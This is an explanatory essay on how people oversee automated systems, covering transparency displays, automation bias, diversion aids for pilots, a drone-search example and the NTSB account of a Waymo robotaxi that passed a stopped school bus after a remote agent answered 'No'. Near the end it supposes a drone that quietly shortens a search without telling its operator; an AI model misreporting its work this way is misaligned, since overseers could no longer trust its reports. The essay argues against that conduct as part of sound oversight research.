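The benefit of transparency is usually moderate. Researchers at the University of Western Australia chose the sample size for *Adaptable Automation Transparency* by assuming an effect of d = 0.43 on accuracy, taken from their earlier studies. If individual gains follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about two in three people did better with more transparency. The participants were 73 students, who chose the better of two vehicles in 150 short missions on a desktop monitor. Tasks like this test how well people check a recommendation, which is only part of handling an emergency.

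Some evidence comes from more realistic work. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. In one experiment, nuclear control room operators rated their awareness higher when they received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing. Self-ratings can rise simply because people feel better informed, but a study of helicopter crews working with unmanned aircraft also found an improvement, using a test of what the crews knew about the situation.

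Transparency can also slow operators down. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reviews simulations based on the SAT model in which performance and trust improved, but workload rose and decisions slowed under some conditions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that transparency tends to help, but that attempts to validate the models are still inconclusive and some designs increase mental demands.

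Some of the difference probably comes from how much work the display leaves to the operator. When a screen lists the drone's battery charge, speed and distance from base, the operator has to calculate whether it can get back. Showing that it will land with five minutes of charge left removes that step. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read is worth showing only if it saves more than 20 seconds later or prevents a mistake that matters more than the delay.

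In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) look for such problems at the design stage by listing each message between person and machine and asking how it could fail. Their example is a hypothetical program that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. Its advice may change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. A busy controller may then start ignoring the advice or follow it without understanding the reasons for it.

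The right amount of information also depends on the operator. According to *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), people who know a task well can often infer what a machine intends by watching it, so they need less explanation. They presumably lose that advantage when something unfamiliar happens.

Software could adapt its explanations to the operator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a design for remotely supervised ships that estimates the operator's state and selects an overview, a rationale, an estimate of uncertainty, a set of alternatives or instructions for an emergency takeover. This could save reading time when time is short. But a screen that changes by itself can create mode confusion, for instance if the software hides a warning because it classes the operator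 as too busy to read it.

### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Explanations give people reasons to agree, and people may then agree with wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A test that reports only the overall share of correct decisions can hide this. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance as follows, and that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation finds the right plan:

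| Hypothetical result | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators accept a right recommendation | 80% | 95% |
| Operators accept a wrong recommendation | 40% | 50% |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right in 5 of 8 missions | 73% | 78% |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right in 2 of 8 missions | 65% | 61% |

The explanation looks helpful in ordinary missions, although it makes misuse more common. When the machine is operating in conditions it was not built for and is usually wrong, the same explanation makes operators perform worse. With these numbers, the explanation does more good than harm only if the machine is right more than 40% of the time.

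Designers therefore need to test a display with both right and wrong recommendations, and report separately how often operators accept each kind. The wrong ones should include plausible mistakes with convincing explanations, since operators will probably catch the absurd ones.

### Showing doubt and disagreement

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, points out that operators of drone swarms see information only after the system has filtered, fused, scored and prioritised it. Any of these steps can remove a disagreement that the operator needs to know about.

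Suppose the search drone's thermal camera indicates a 95% chance that someone is on a roof, and its video camera indicates 5%. A program that averages the two will display 50%, as it would if both cameras indicated 50%, but the operator should respond differently in each case. The drone should probably fly closer if both readings are 50%. If the readings conflict, the operator should think about what could be warm but look nothing like a person, such as a chimney or someone under a tarpaulin.

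An average also treats both inputs as equally reliable. Larwood and colleagues warn that a system that ignores the uncertainty of its inputs will struggle when a doubtful one contradicts a very certain one. A better screen would keep the sources separate:

| Source | Is someone on the roof? | Age of data | Known problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermal camera | Probably (95%) | 2 seconds | None |
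| Video camera | Probably not (5%) | 2 seconds | Glare from the water |
| Emergency calls | No call received | 40 minutes | Phone network is down |

The glare gives the operator a reason to discount the video. The last row also matters, because the lack of a call means little when nobody can phone. A system that showed only a single score could have counted the lack of a call as evidence that the roof was empty.

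Operators can't read a table like this for every object. The main screen could show a short summary, mark where sources disagree, and open the details on request. It should also keep small fluctuations from causing large changes on the display. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green above 50% and red below, which flips back and forth when the value hovers around 50%. One remedy is to turn it green only above 60% and red only below 40%, leaving it unchanged in between.

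Simply telling people how confident the machine is may not help. The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also labelled some advice "somewhat" confident and some "highly" confident, but the labels did not improve accuracy. Perhaps people can judge from such a label how much to doubt the advice, but not what to check. More detailed displays of uncertainty might work better.

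Confidence scores are also least dependable in unforeseen events. Even if a program has been right in 95% of the past cases it scored at 95%, that record is a weak basis for trusting its score on a scene unlike any of them. A separate warning that conditions are unusual would help, but Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have difficulty detecting its design limits.

### The Austin school bus

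Sometimes the machine needs clarification from a person. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to remote assistance workers, who advise the car but do not drive it. They gave a wrong answer, and the car drove on.

In March, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to it, the bus had stopped in clear weather at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The robotaxi was empty and coming from the opposite direction, and it was the first vehicle to stop.

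Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The robotaxi sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the robotaxi followed, and there was no crash.

The preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No". It also omits what the agent could see, how long the answer took, and how the car's own software had classified the lights. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing vehicles had prompted the question, but the NTSB does not make that link.

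Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over a different problem with school buses. It told the US road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars which had stopped for a bus sometimes moved off again because their software calculated that they might be blocking it. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 17 November. In the January incident, the car moved after a human answered its question, so the cause may have been different, but the NTSB has not ruled out that the software contributed.

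The investigations have since widened. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added an incident from 25 March. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. None of this explains the agent's answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

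### What the yes/no question left out

Even without knowing why the agent answered "No", it is possible to see weaknesses in the question. It asks two things at once, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could therefore mean several things, and each calls for a different response:

| What the agent might mean by "No" | What the car should do |
| --- | --- |
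| That is not a school bus | Check for any other reason to stay stopped |
| It is a school bus, but its signals are off | Pass slowly, watching for children |
| I can't see any signals from here | Stay stopped and send a better view |
| The signals were off in the picture I saw | Check whether they have come on since |

The wording also doesn't say what the car will do after each answer. An agent who thinks the task is just to label a picture may take less care than one who knows that "No" will send a car past a bus. A clearer version would be: "The car has stopped for a possible school bus. Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?" The choices could be "Yes", "No, I can see that they are off" and "I can't tell", with a note that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "No".

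The agent also needs context. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents respond to specific requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles. An agent therefore starts without the understanding of the scene that someone watching the road would have. A few seconds of video from before the question would show the bus stopping and its arms coming out. It would also show the lights flashing, whereas a single picture can catch them while they are dark. The screen could add a close-up of the bus and mark what the car's software had detected.

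Some remote workers already receive more than a question from the car. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Christopher Nalevanko of the robotaxi company Zoox (2026) wrote that its workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's agent had a similar view in January.

Time pressure may also matter. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that agents answer in seconds on average and that the company measures them on correctness and handling time. Measuring speed encourages agents to answer before they are sure, unless "I can't tell" counts as a good answer. McNamara also wrote that a car may ask for help even when it can proceed confidently, and that cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. The extra requests provide a safety check, but if nearly all of them turn out to be harmless,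 agents may start to assume that the next one is too, as operators do with frequent false alarms.

The other traffic could also have misled the agent. Four vehicles had already passed the bus illegally, and someone who saw them might reasonably have assumed that its signals were off. A prompt that pointed to the lights and stop arms would have directed the agent's attention to better evidence.

Longo describes a more general risk that organisations turn their oversight rules into prompts, leaving operators formally responsible but with no practical way to object or offer another interpretation. For example, a person who can only click "Yes" or "No" may still get the blame if the answer is wrong.

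### When the answer conflicts with the sensors

A person's answer is evidence, and the car should weigh it against its other evidence. Suppose the car's software is 95% sure that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals would be active in 950 and off in 50. Agents would wrongly answer "No" in 19 of the 950 and rightly answer "No" in 49 of the 50. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

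19 / (19 + 49) = 28%

The agents are highly accurate, but more than a quarter of their "No" answers in this situation are wrong. If the software had been only 50% sure, 2% of them would be wrong. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the software's estimate in Austin or the agents' error rate.

The certainty required before the car goes depends on how bad a mistake would be. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. In the 95% example, even a second agent who independently answered "No" would only reduce that chance to 0.8%. Two agents looking at the same poor picture are likely to make the same mistake, so the second answer would reduce the chance even less.

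The car should therefore treat the two answers differently. It can act on "Yes, stay stopped" immediately, because a mistaken "Yes" only causes a delay. If a "No" contradicts its sensors, the car should ask again with a message such as "The left camera shows an extended stop arm. Please look again," and a close-up of the arm. If the conflict remains, the car should wait until the arm folds in. Any answer about something that can change should expire after a few seconds.

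Seven autonomous vehicle companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo puts the median one-way delay for its US centres at about 0.15 seconds. A delay that short probably doesn't explain the error, because the stop arms were still out as the car passed. A much longer delay or a frozen picture could still have caused it.

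The companies may also have had a narrower kind of danger in mind. McNamara wrote that Waymo's car is designed to reject suggested paths that are unsafe under current conditions. A path past a school bus can be clear of obstacles and still be illegal and dangerous, because a child may step out a moment later. A collision check would not stop the car, especially if the software had accepted the agent's "No" as a fact about the bus. To catch the mistake, the software would have to check the answer against its sensor data before using it to plan a path.

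A car that makes such checks may block traffic while it waits for better evidence, and each repeated question takes up an agent's time. For a school bus, the delay is usually short and ends when the bus folds in its stop arms and drives away. With a fallen cable or a police officer's ambiguous gesture, there may be no clear sign that the wait is over, so the car and the agent will eventually have to choose between imperfect options.

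## Comparing the options: continue, redirect or halt

An operator who has some idea of what is wrong can usually let the system continue, redirect it to work in a different way, or halt it. Unforeseen events make the choice hard because the operator often has to choose before knowing how serious the trouble is.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a motor on the flood-search drone starts to vibrate in a way the operator has never seen. Losing the drone would carry a penalty of 1,000, in units that could stand for money or for harm to the people waiting to be found. Landing at once on the nearest dry ground removes the danger but carries a penalty of 50 because the search stops. Flying on slowly, with gentle turns, carries a penalty of 10 for lost search time and prevents 80% of the losses that would otherwise occur.

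Write p for the probability of losing the drone if it continues as before. An option's expected loss is what it would cost on average if the same situation came up many times:

| Option | Expected loss | If p = 1% | If p = 10% | If p = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 1,000p | **10** | 100 | 300 |
| Redirect (fly slowly) | 10 + 200p | 12 | **30** | 70 |
| Halt (land now) | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

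Continuing and redirecting have the same expected loss when 1,000p = 10 + 200p, which gives p = 1.25%. Redirecting and halting have the same expected loss when 10 + 200p = 50, which gives p = 20%. The operator should therefore continue below 1.25%, redirect between 1.25% and 20%, and halt above 20%.

The operator doesn't need to know p exactly. An operator who can only place it between 3% and 15% already knows to redirect. A display may therefore be more useful if it shows the thresholds rather than a single estimate of the risk, since it is easier to judge whether the risk is above one in five than to estimate it.

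The thresholds depend on the costs. If the only dry ground were an island and someone had to fetch the drone by boat, halting might cost 150, and redirecting would remain the best choice up to 70%. A fixed rule such as "land whenever a motor vibrates" would therefore be right only in some places.

### What a check is worth

The operator could also look for more evidence before deciding. At p = 10%, the best choice without a check is to redirect, with an expected loss of 30. With a perfect, instant check, the operator would land in the 10% of cases where the motor is failing, with a loss of 50, and continue without loss in the other 90%. The expected loss would fall to 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the check is worth up to 25. It would be worth the most at p = 20%, where redirecting and halting are equally good and the check would reduce the expected loss by 40. At p = 90% it would be worth only 5, because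 the operator would usually land anyway.

In practice, checks take time. If a failing motor is equally likely to give out at any moment in the next 20 minutes, each minute of waiting adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 950 = 4.75 to the expected loss, where 950 is the difference between losing the drone and landing it. A delay of a little over five minutes therefore cancels the check's value of 25.

The operator can also slow the drone down first and check afterwards. If flying slowly cuts the danger by 80% during the check as well, the expected losses are:

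| Length of check | Continue while checking | Redirect, then check | Redirect without checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant | **5** | 15 | 30 |
| 2 minutes | **14.5** | 16.9 | 30 |
| 4 minutes | 24 | **18.8** | 30 |
| 6 minutes | 33.5 | **20.7** | 30 |

If a check will take longer than about two and a half minutes, redirecting first is the better option. Actions that sacrifice little and can later be undone therefore have value beyond their direct effect, because they make it safer for the operator to find out what is wrong.

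Organisations can make this choice harder than it would be on the arithmetic alone. In an air traffic control experiment, Dekker and Woods presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with incidents from a proposed system in which controllers would step in only for exceptions. They found that this put controllers in a double bind over when to intervene. Intervening early may look unnecessary afterwards, but intervening late leaves little time for anything to work.

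### What the numbers leave out

In an unforeseen event, nobody has a record of similar cases for estimating p or the 80%. The model also assumes that halting is safe, although a drone with a bad motor may crash while landing. It adds up harms to different people, so it treats the owner's loss of a drone and a stranded camper's longer wait as interchangeable.

The model's most serious limitation may be that it compares only the options on the list, and more careful probability estimates would not reveal the missing ones. For example, a colleague might have a second drone nearby that could take over the search, in which case landing the first would have almost no downside.

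### Four kinds of decision support

Few operators can do this arithmetic in an emergency, so designers often have software do some of the comparing. When Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems, they concluded that existing displays and tools did not meet the needs of people who monitor such systems and intervene in them. Software can help with the choice in at least four ways:

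| Support | What goes in | What the operator sees | Where it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One recommendation | Sensor data and a model of risks and costs | "Fly slowly", perhaps with reasons | The model omits something, and the operator has nothing to compare the advice with |
| Several options with predicted outcomes | The same data, plus a forecast for each option | Continue, fly slowly and land, each with its risk and lost search time | One bad assumption spoils every forecast, or the best option is missing |
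| Criticism of the operator's plan | The plan, and rules or a model to test it | "This route leaves no battery reserve" | The operator has no plan yet, or the software cannot test for the flaw |
| Evidence for and against each hypothesis | Possible explanations, and how each reading bears on them | "Motor failing: heat for, steady speed against" | The true cause is not listed, or there is no time to weigh the evidence |

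Suppose the second drone has just taken over the search, but the software hasn't been updated. A program that gives one recommendation will still advise flying slowly, and the operator has to guess that the advice rests on an outdated penalty for lost search time. If the program shows several options, the operator can see "lost search time: 50" beside the landing option and disregard it. An operator who plans to land can just as easily dismiss the objection "search unfinished". The display of evidence about the motor is unaffected, but it leaves the operator to work out what to do.

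Criticising an operator's plan fits how experts tend to decide, which is to think of one action and imagine how it would go. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites a study by Jenny Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists that supports this approach. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who fixated on their initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Software could prompt operators to look for evidence against their plans, but they may also learn which plans trigger objections and change them just enough to avoid the message.

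### When the computer suggests a route first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how the timing of a computer's suggestions affects decisions. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the same software:

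- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

All three gave access to the same weather data, and every pilot worked through the same four cases. One important weakness of the software was that it treated weather forecasts as certain.

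This mattered most in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The automatic suggestion was an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A western route was better. One of the ten pilots who sketched routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of the ten who could request suggestions and four of the ten who got one automatically.

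The pilots who accepted the bad route had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the ten who sketched. Several considered the western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then accepted the computer's suggestion, which they examined less critically. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

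With ten pilots per group, a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. The first case is stronger evidence of an effect. The computer's route passed fairly close to a storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose it. Only two of the ten sketchers did, while six stayed farther away. Both routes were reasonable, but the difference shows how the software changed what pilots thought about. Sketchers had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the point where it passed the storm and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a map of the whole country and saw a line that cleared the storm.

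Sketching also led to some poor routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketcher flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple advice to automate less so that people stay involved. They suggested that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them, but warned that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered.

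The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Drawing on both groups, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports that a suggestion made early in a person's evaluation can change both how they assess the situation and which option they pick. This weakens the usual safeguard of having a human make the final decision, because the suggestion has already influenced that human.

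### Choosing where to divert

Diverting an airliner involves a similar choice between carrying on and stopping early. On a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, and the extra drag made the aircraft burn more fuel. The captain tried to reach Vienna instead of landing at nearby Zagreb, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed just short of the runway.

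Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, use this case to illustrate why crews might want help. They showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups of a diversion aid and described a passenger having a heart attack. One mock-up ranked airports by criteria that the pilot could edit. The other flagged possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a storm on the way, but did not rank the airports. Five pilots preferred the ranking and two preferred the flags. Five of the eight said they would like a combination.

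*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 32 airline pilots flew a simulator with a diversion aid on a tablet. Eight pilots used each of the aid's four versions, and all of them faced an engine failure, a heart attack and then the closure of Hamburg airport. The last scenario was based on one pilot's account of a real flight to Hamburg that had to divert. Hanover was the usual alternative, but the pilot expected much of Hamburg's traffic to go there too, and landed elsewhere while there was still plenty of fuel. In the simulator, the aid favoured Hanover because it did not consider traffic.

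| Version of the aid | What it added to a table of airport data | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, once the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted problems, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | Highlighted problems before the emergency, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

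Only the difference between the recommendations and the basic version was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Even there, the size of the effect is very uncertain, since the estimated sixfold increase in risk has a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. Still, its direction matches the flight-planning study. Two of the three pilots who at first ignored the recommendations and thought for themselves were the only two in that group who considered the traffic.

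Highlights could also mislead. The software marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots with the basic version barely mentioned the wet runways, but several who saw the red marks came to favour Hanover even though they judged the runways safe. Extra warnings can therefore do harm, because a warning about one option works as a recommendation for the others.

After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three enhanced versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with the basic table. Surprisingly, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with continuous support. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Pilots with the combined version had used the highlights to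 prepare a plan before anything went wrong, and the recommendation confirmed it, while those with recommendations alone had to check the recommendation from scratch.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. This was their most common question, and it suggests that an aid should state what it has left out. A general notice is probably not enough. Zhang and colleagues had told every pilot that the aid considered only what was in the table, but six of the eight with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. One pilot suggested a blank column for factors the designers had not thought of. A column headed "traffic" with every cell empty would make the gap hard to miss, but the pilot would have to think of traffic first.

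### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller argues that today's decision aids give an answer and then justify it, and that they would be more useful if they let people choose which options to consider and showed the evidence for and against each. Miller calls this approach "evaluative AI". In an example about skin cancer, the program narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without indicating which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it, and can then check the other two in the same way.

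Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures how much each piece of evidence matters:

weight of evidence = log (chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is true / chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For the drone, suppose a failing motor runs hot 60% of the time and a healthy one 10% of the time. Heat then multiplies the odds of failure by 6. Suppose also that the drone holds a steady speed 30% of the time with a failing motor and 90% of the time with a healthy one. Steady speed then divides the odds by 3. The operator began with a 10% probability of failure, or odds of 1 to 9. Heat alone raises this to 40%, above the 20% threshold for landing. Adding the steady speed lowers the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%, which is below the threshold, so the operator should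 keep flying slowly.

A program that recommended landing and listed only the reasons for landing would have shown the heat but not the steady speed. The calculation assumes that the two readings are independent, though, as does the two-sensor alarm described earlier.

In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for all three price bands made more accurate decisions than people who saw a program's recommendation with its evidence, and followed the program's mistakes less often. However, they were also slightly more likely to reject the program's answer when it was right.

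The accuracy benefit did not appear in a newer test with a language model. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. Most participants had help prepared with GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among those who got a recommendation, those who explored the evidence without one, and those who had no help. People with only a recommendation took 29 seconds on average, and people exploring the evidence took 49.

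The designs did change which mistakes people made. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence needed about as much as people with no help. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether a theme was present, but recommendations still led them to accept less evidence.

Benk and Miller treat the lower standard as a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on the question the operator is answering. Suppose two operators each judge 50 real dangers and 50 false ones. One misses 10 dangers and halts needlessly 10 times, while the other misses 5 and halts needlessly 15 times. Both are right 80% of the time. If a missed danger is given a weight of 1,000 and a needless halt a weight of 50, the first operator's mistakes total 10,500 and the second's total 5,750. A lower standard for "there is a danger"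 can therefore be an improvement, but a lower standard for "it is safe to go" would be much worse, so designers need to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

Whether the extra 20 seconds matter depends on the emergency. The drone's failing motor might last up to 20 minutes, so the delay adds only about 1.6 to the expected loss. If the motor would last a minute at most, the delay would add about 31, more than a perfect check is worth. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions that leave time to explore the options.

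Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 fact-checking study, offers some reassurance, since 64% of participants opened both available documents for every claim and only three of the 208 opened neither. However, an operator with a vibrating drone may not expect to read documents as fact-checkers do. In *Less or More* (2025), a test of language-model recommendations on very small screens, explanations slowed people's choices, though short, structured ones slowed them less than unstructured text. Showing them all the time raised acceptance of the recommendations by about 7 percentage points, which helps only if the recommendations are good.

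Language models could also help when an option is missing, because they can propose explanations and actions that no designer listed. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several AI models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the hypotheses using formal rules of argument. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the idea on operators. The models might also all miss the same things.

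### Automation bias and what reduces it

The pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic illustrate automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue or recommendation despite available evidence against it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two kinds of error this bias causes. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction.

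Automation bias can occur without AI or time pressure. Because its accounting software showed money missing, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. Kahn and colleagues note that the Post Office preferred to believe in hundreds of thefts, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault.

The most direct remedy is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by asking for their own decision first or delaying the recommendation. Miller reports that in experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, such measures slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. In studies that Le and colleagues review, radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were. For an operator with little time, a forced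 delay also has the disadvantage worked out for the drone.

Continuous support may avoid some of this problem, because operators do their independent thinking before the emergency. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two other tools that add some friction: "reflection machines", which prompt people to examine their reasons, and "defeaters", which are grounds for doubting a conclusion. In the Hamburg scenario, a defeater might be "Other flights are also diverting to Hanover". This would probably work better than a general reminder to be careful, but someone has to supply the information.

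Training and warnings help less if people can skip them. After Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 over misuse of its driver assistance, it added more prominent alerts and extra checks through a software update. Tesla didn't require any training, and Kahn and colleagues report that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. US regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024.

### Is it an error to follow a reliable aid?

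If an aid is nearly always right, checking every recommendation wastes time. Suppose a check costs $2 and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs $500. Checking saves money only if the aid is wrong more than 2/500 = 0.4% of the time. An operator whose aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases is right not to check, even though never checking will eventually lead to an accident. Investigators who see only that accident may call the operator biased.

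Seven of the eight pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they would need to be able to rely on a diversion aid, but six of the eight also said they would double-check it. One pilot asked about questioning the aid's answer, "Do I have to do that every single time?" The team's explanation is that pilots want to use the aid as one part of their own reasoning and don't want judging it to become their main task.

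Layton and colleagues object to the label "overreliance" for a different reason. They call it shallow because it doesn't explain what the design led pilots to look at. If designers know that pilots never zoomed in on the storm, they can change the map instead of responding to overreliance with a warning message.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators can be at fault, and they distinguish two cases. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without checking easily available evidence, which may be negligent. In strong automation bias, they know of contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, giving up the judgment they were there to exercise. Some of the pilots in the San Antonio case fit neither description well, since they looked at plenty of evidence but weighed it badly.

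The argument from reliability is sound for routine work, but it depends on the aid's error rate staying the same. If unfamiliar conditions raise that rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a check with a penalty of 2 prevents an average loss of 50, and skipping it is no longer sensible. We can expect operators to change this habit only if something shows them that conditions have changed.

How thoroughly operators should compare options also depends on how much time they have. When Hamburg closed, the pilots were in no hurry and could have asked air traffic control about Hanover, so not considering the traffic seems like an error. In the heart attack scenario, 31 of the same 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest airport and the aid's recommendation, and many barely looked at the alternatives. That was probably the right way to decide with a passenger's life at risk.

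## Redirecting a system while it keeps working

An operator could redirect the vibrating drone by telling it to fly slowly. Most problems need a more specific correction, and the operator has to decide how much detail to give. A brief command leaves more decisions to software that may be working from a wrong assessment of the situation, while a detailed one takes longer to give and can itself be wrong.

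### One drone and some unexpected smoke

Suppose the flood-search drone is on its way to the campsite when smoke from a burning boatyard drifts across its route. The drone's designers planned for rain and wind but not smoke. The software classifies the smoke as fog, which its rules allow it to fly through, but the operator can see flames on the video.

| Command | Example | What the drone still works out |
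| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the goal | "Leave the campsite and look for people near the boatyard" | Where to look and how to get there |
| Set a priority | "Finding people matters more than saving time" | Each trade-off along the way |
| Add a constraint | "Stay upwind of the boatyard" | The route, and how to change it if the wind turns |
| Forbid an area | A line drawn around the smoke on the map | A route outside the line |
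| Pick among plans | "Take the northern route, which is 3 minutes longer" | Turns, speeds and heights |
| Edit a step | "Cross the river at the bridge, then carry on" | The remaining steps |

The best command depends on what the drone has got wrong. "Avoid smoke" would do nothing, because the software has classified the smoke as fog. A line drawn on the map works even if the drone cannot recognise smoke, but in a wind of 5 metres a second the smoke can travel 600 metres in two minutes, and the line will then be in the wrong place. "Stay upwind" remains useful for longer, if the drone measures the wind correctly.

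In *Delegation Architectures*, Christopher Miller (2005) describes five ways to delegate to a machine: give it a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to achieve, or priorities. A machine with a goal may use any means to reach it. A machine with a plan should follow it whatever the outcome, so a drone told to fly the northern route to the campsite would do so even if the campers had left. Miller suggests giving priorities when supervisors must write instructions in advance for circumstances they can't anticipate.

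With the first four kinds of instruction, the machine must either comply or report that it can't. Suppose the drone has 18 minutes of battery left, and the detour takes 8 minutes, the search 6 and the return 7. That totals 21 minutes, so the drone can't obey every instruction. If it shortens the search without telling the operator, the operator may believe the whole campsite is empty. It should report that it is 3 minutes short and ask which instruction to relax.

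Operators may need several kinds of command for one problem. Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a simulated search-and-rescue platform in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*. When a ground robot meets debris, the operator backs it away with a joystick, commits to another route, and then tells it to prioritize stability over speed. An interface that accepted only goals or only joystick input would have made part of this awkward.

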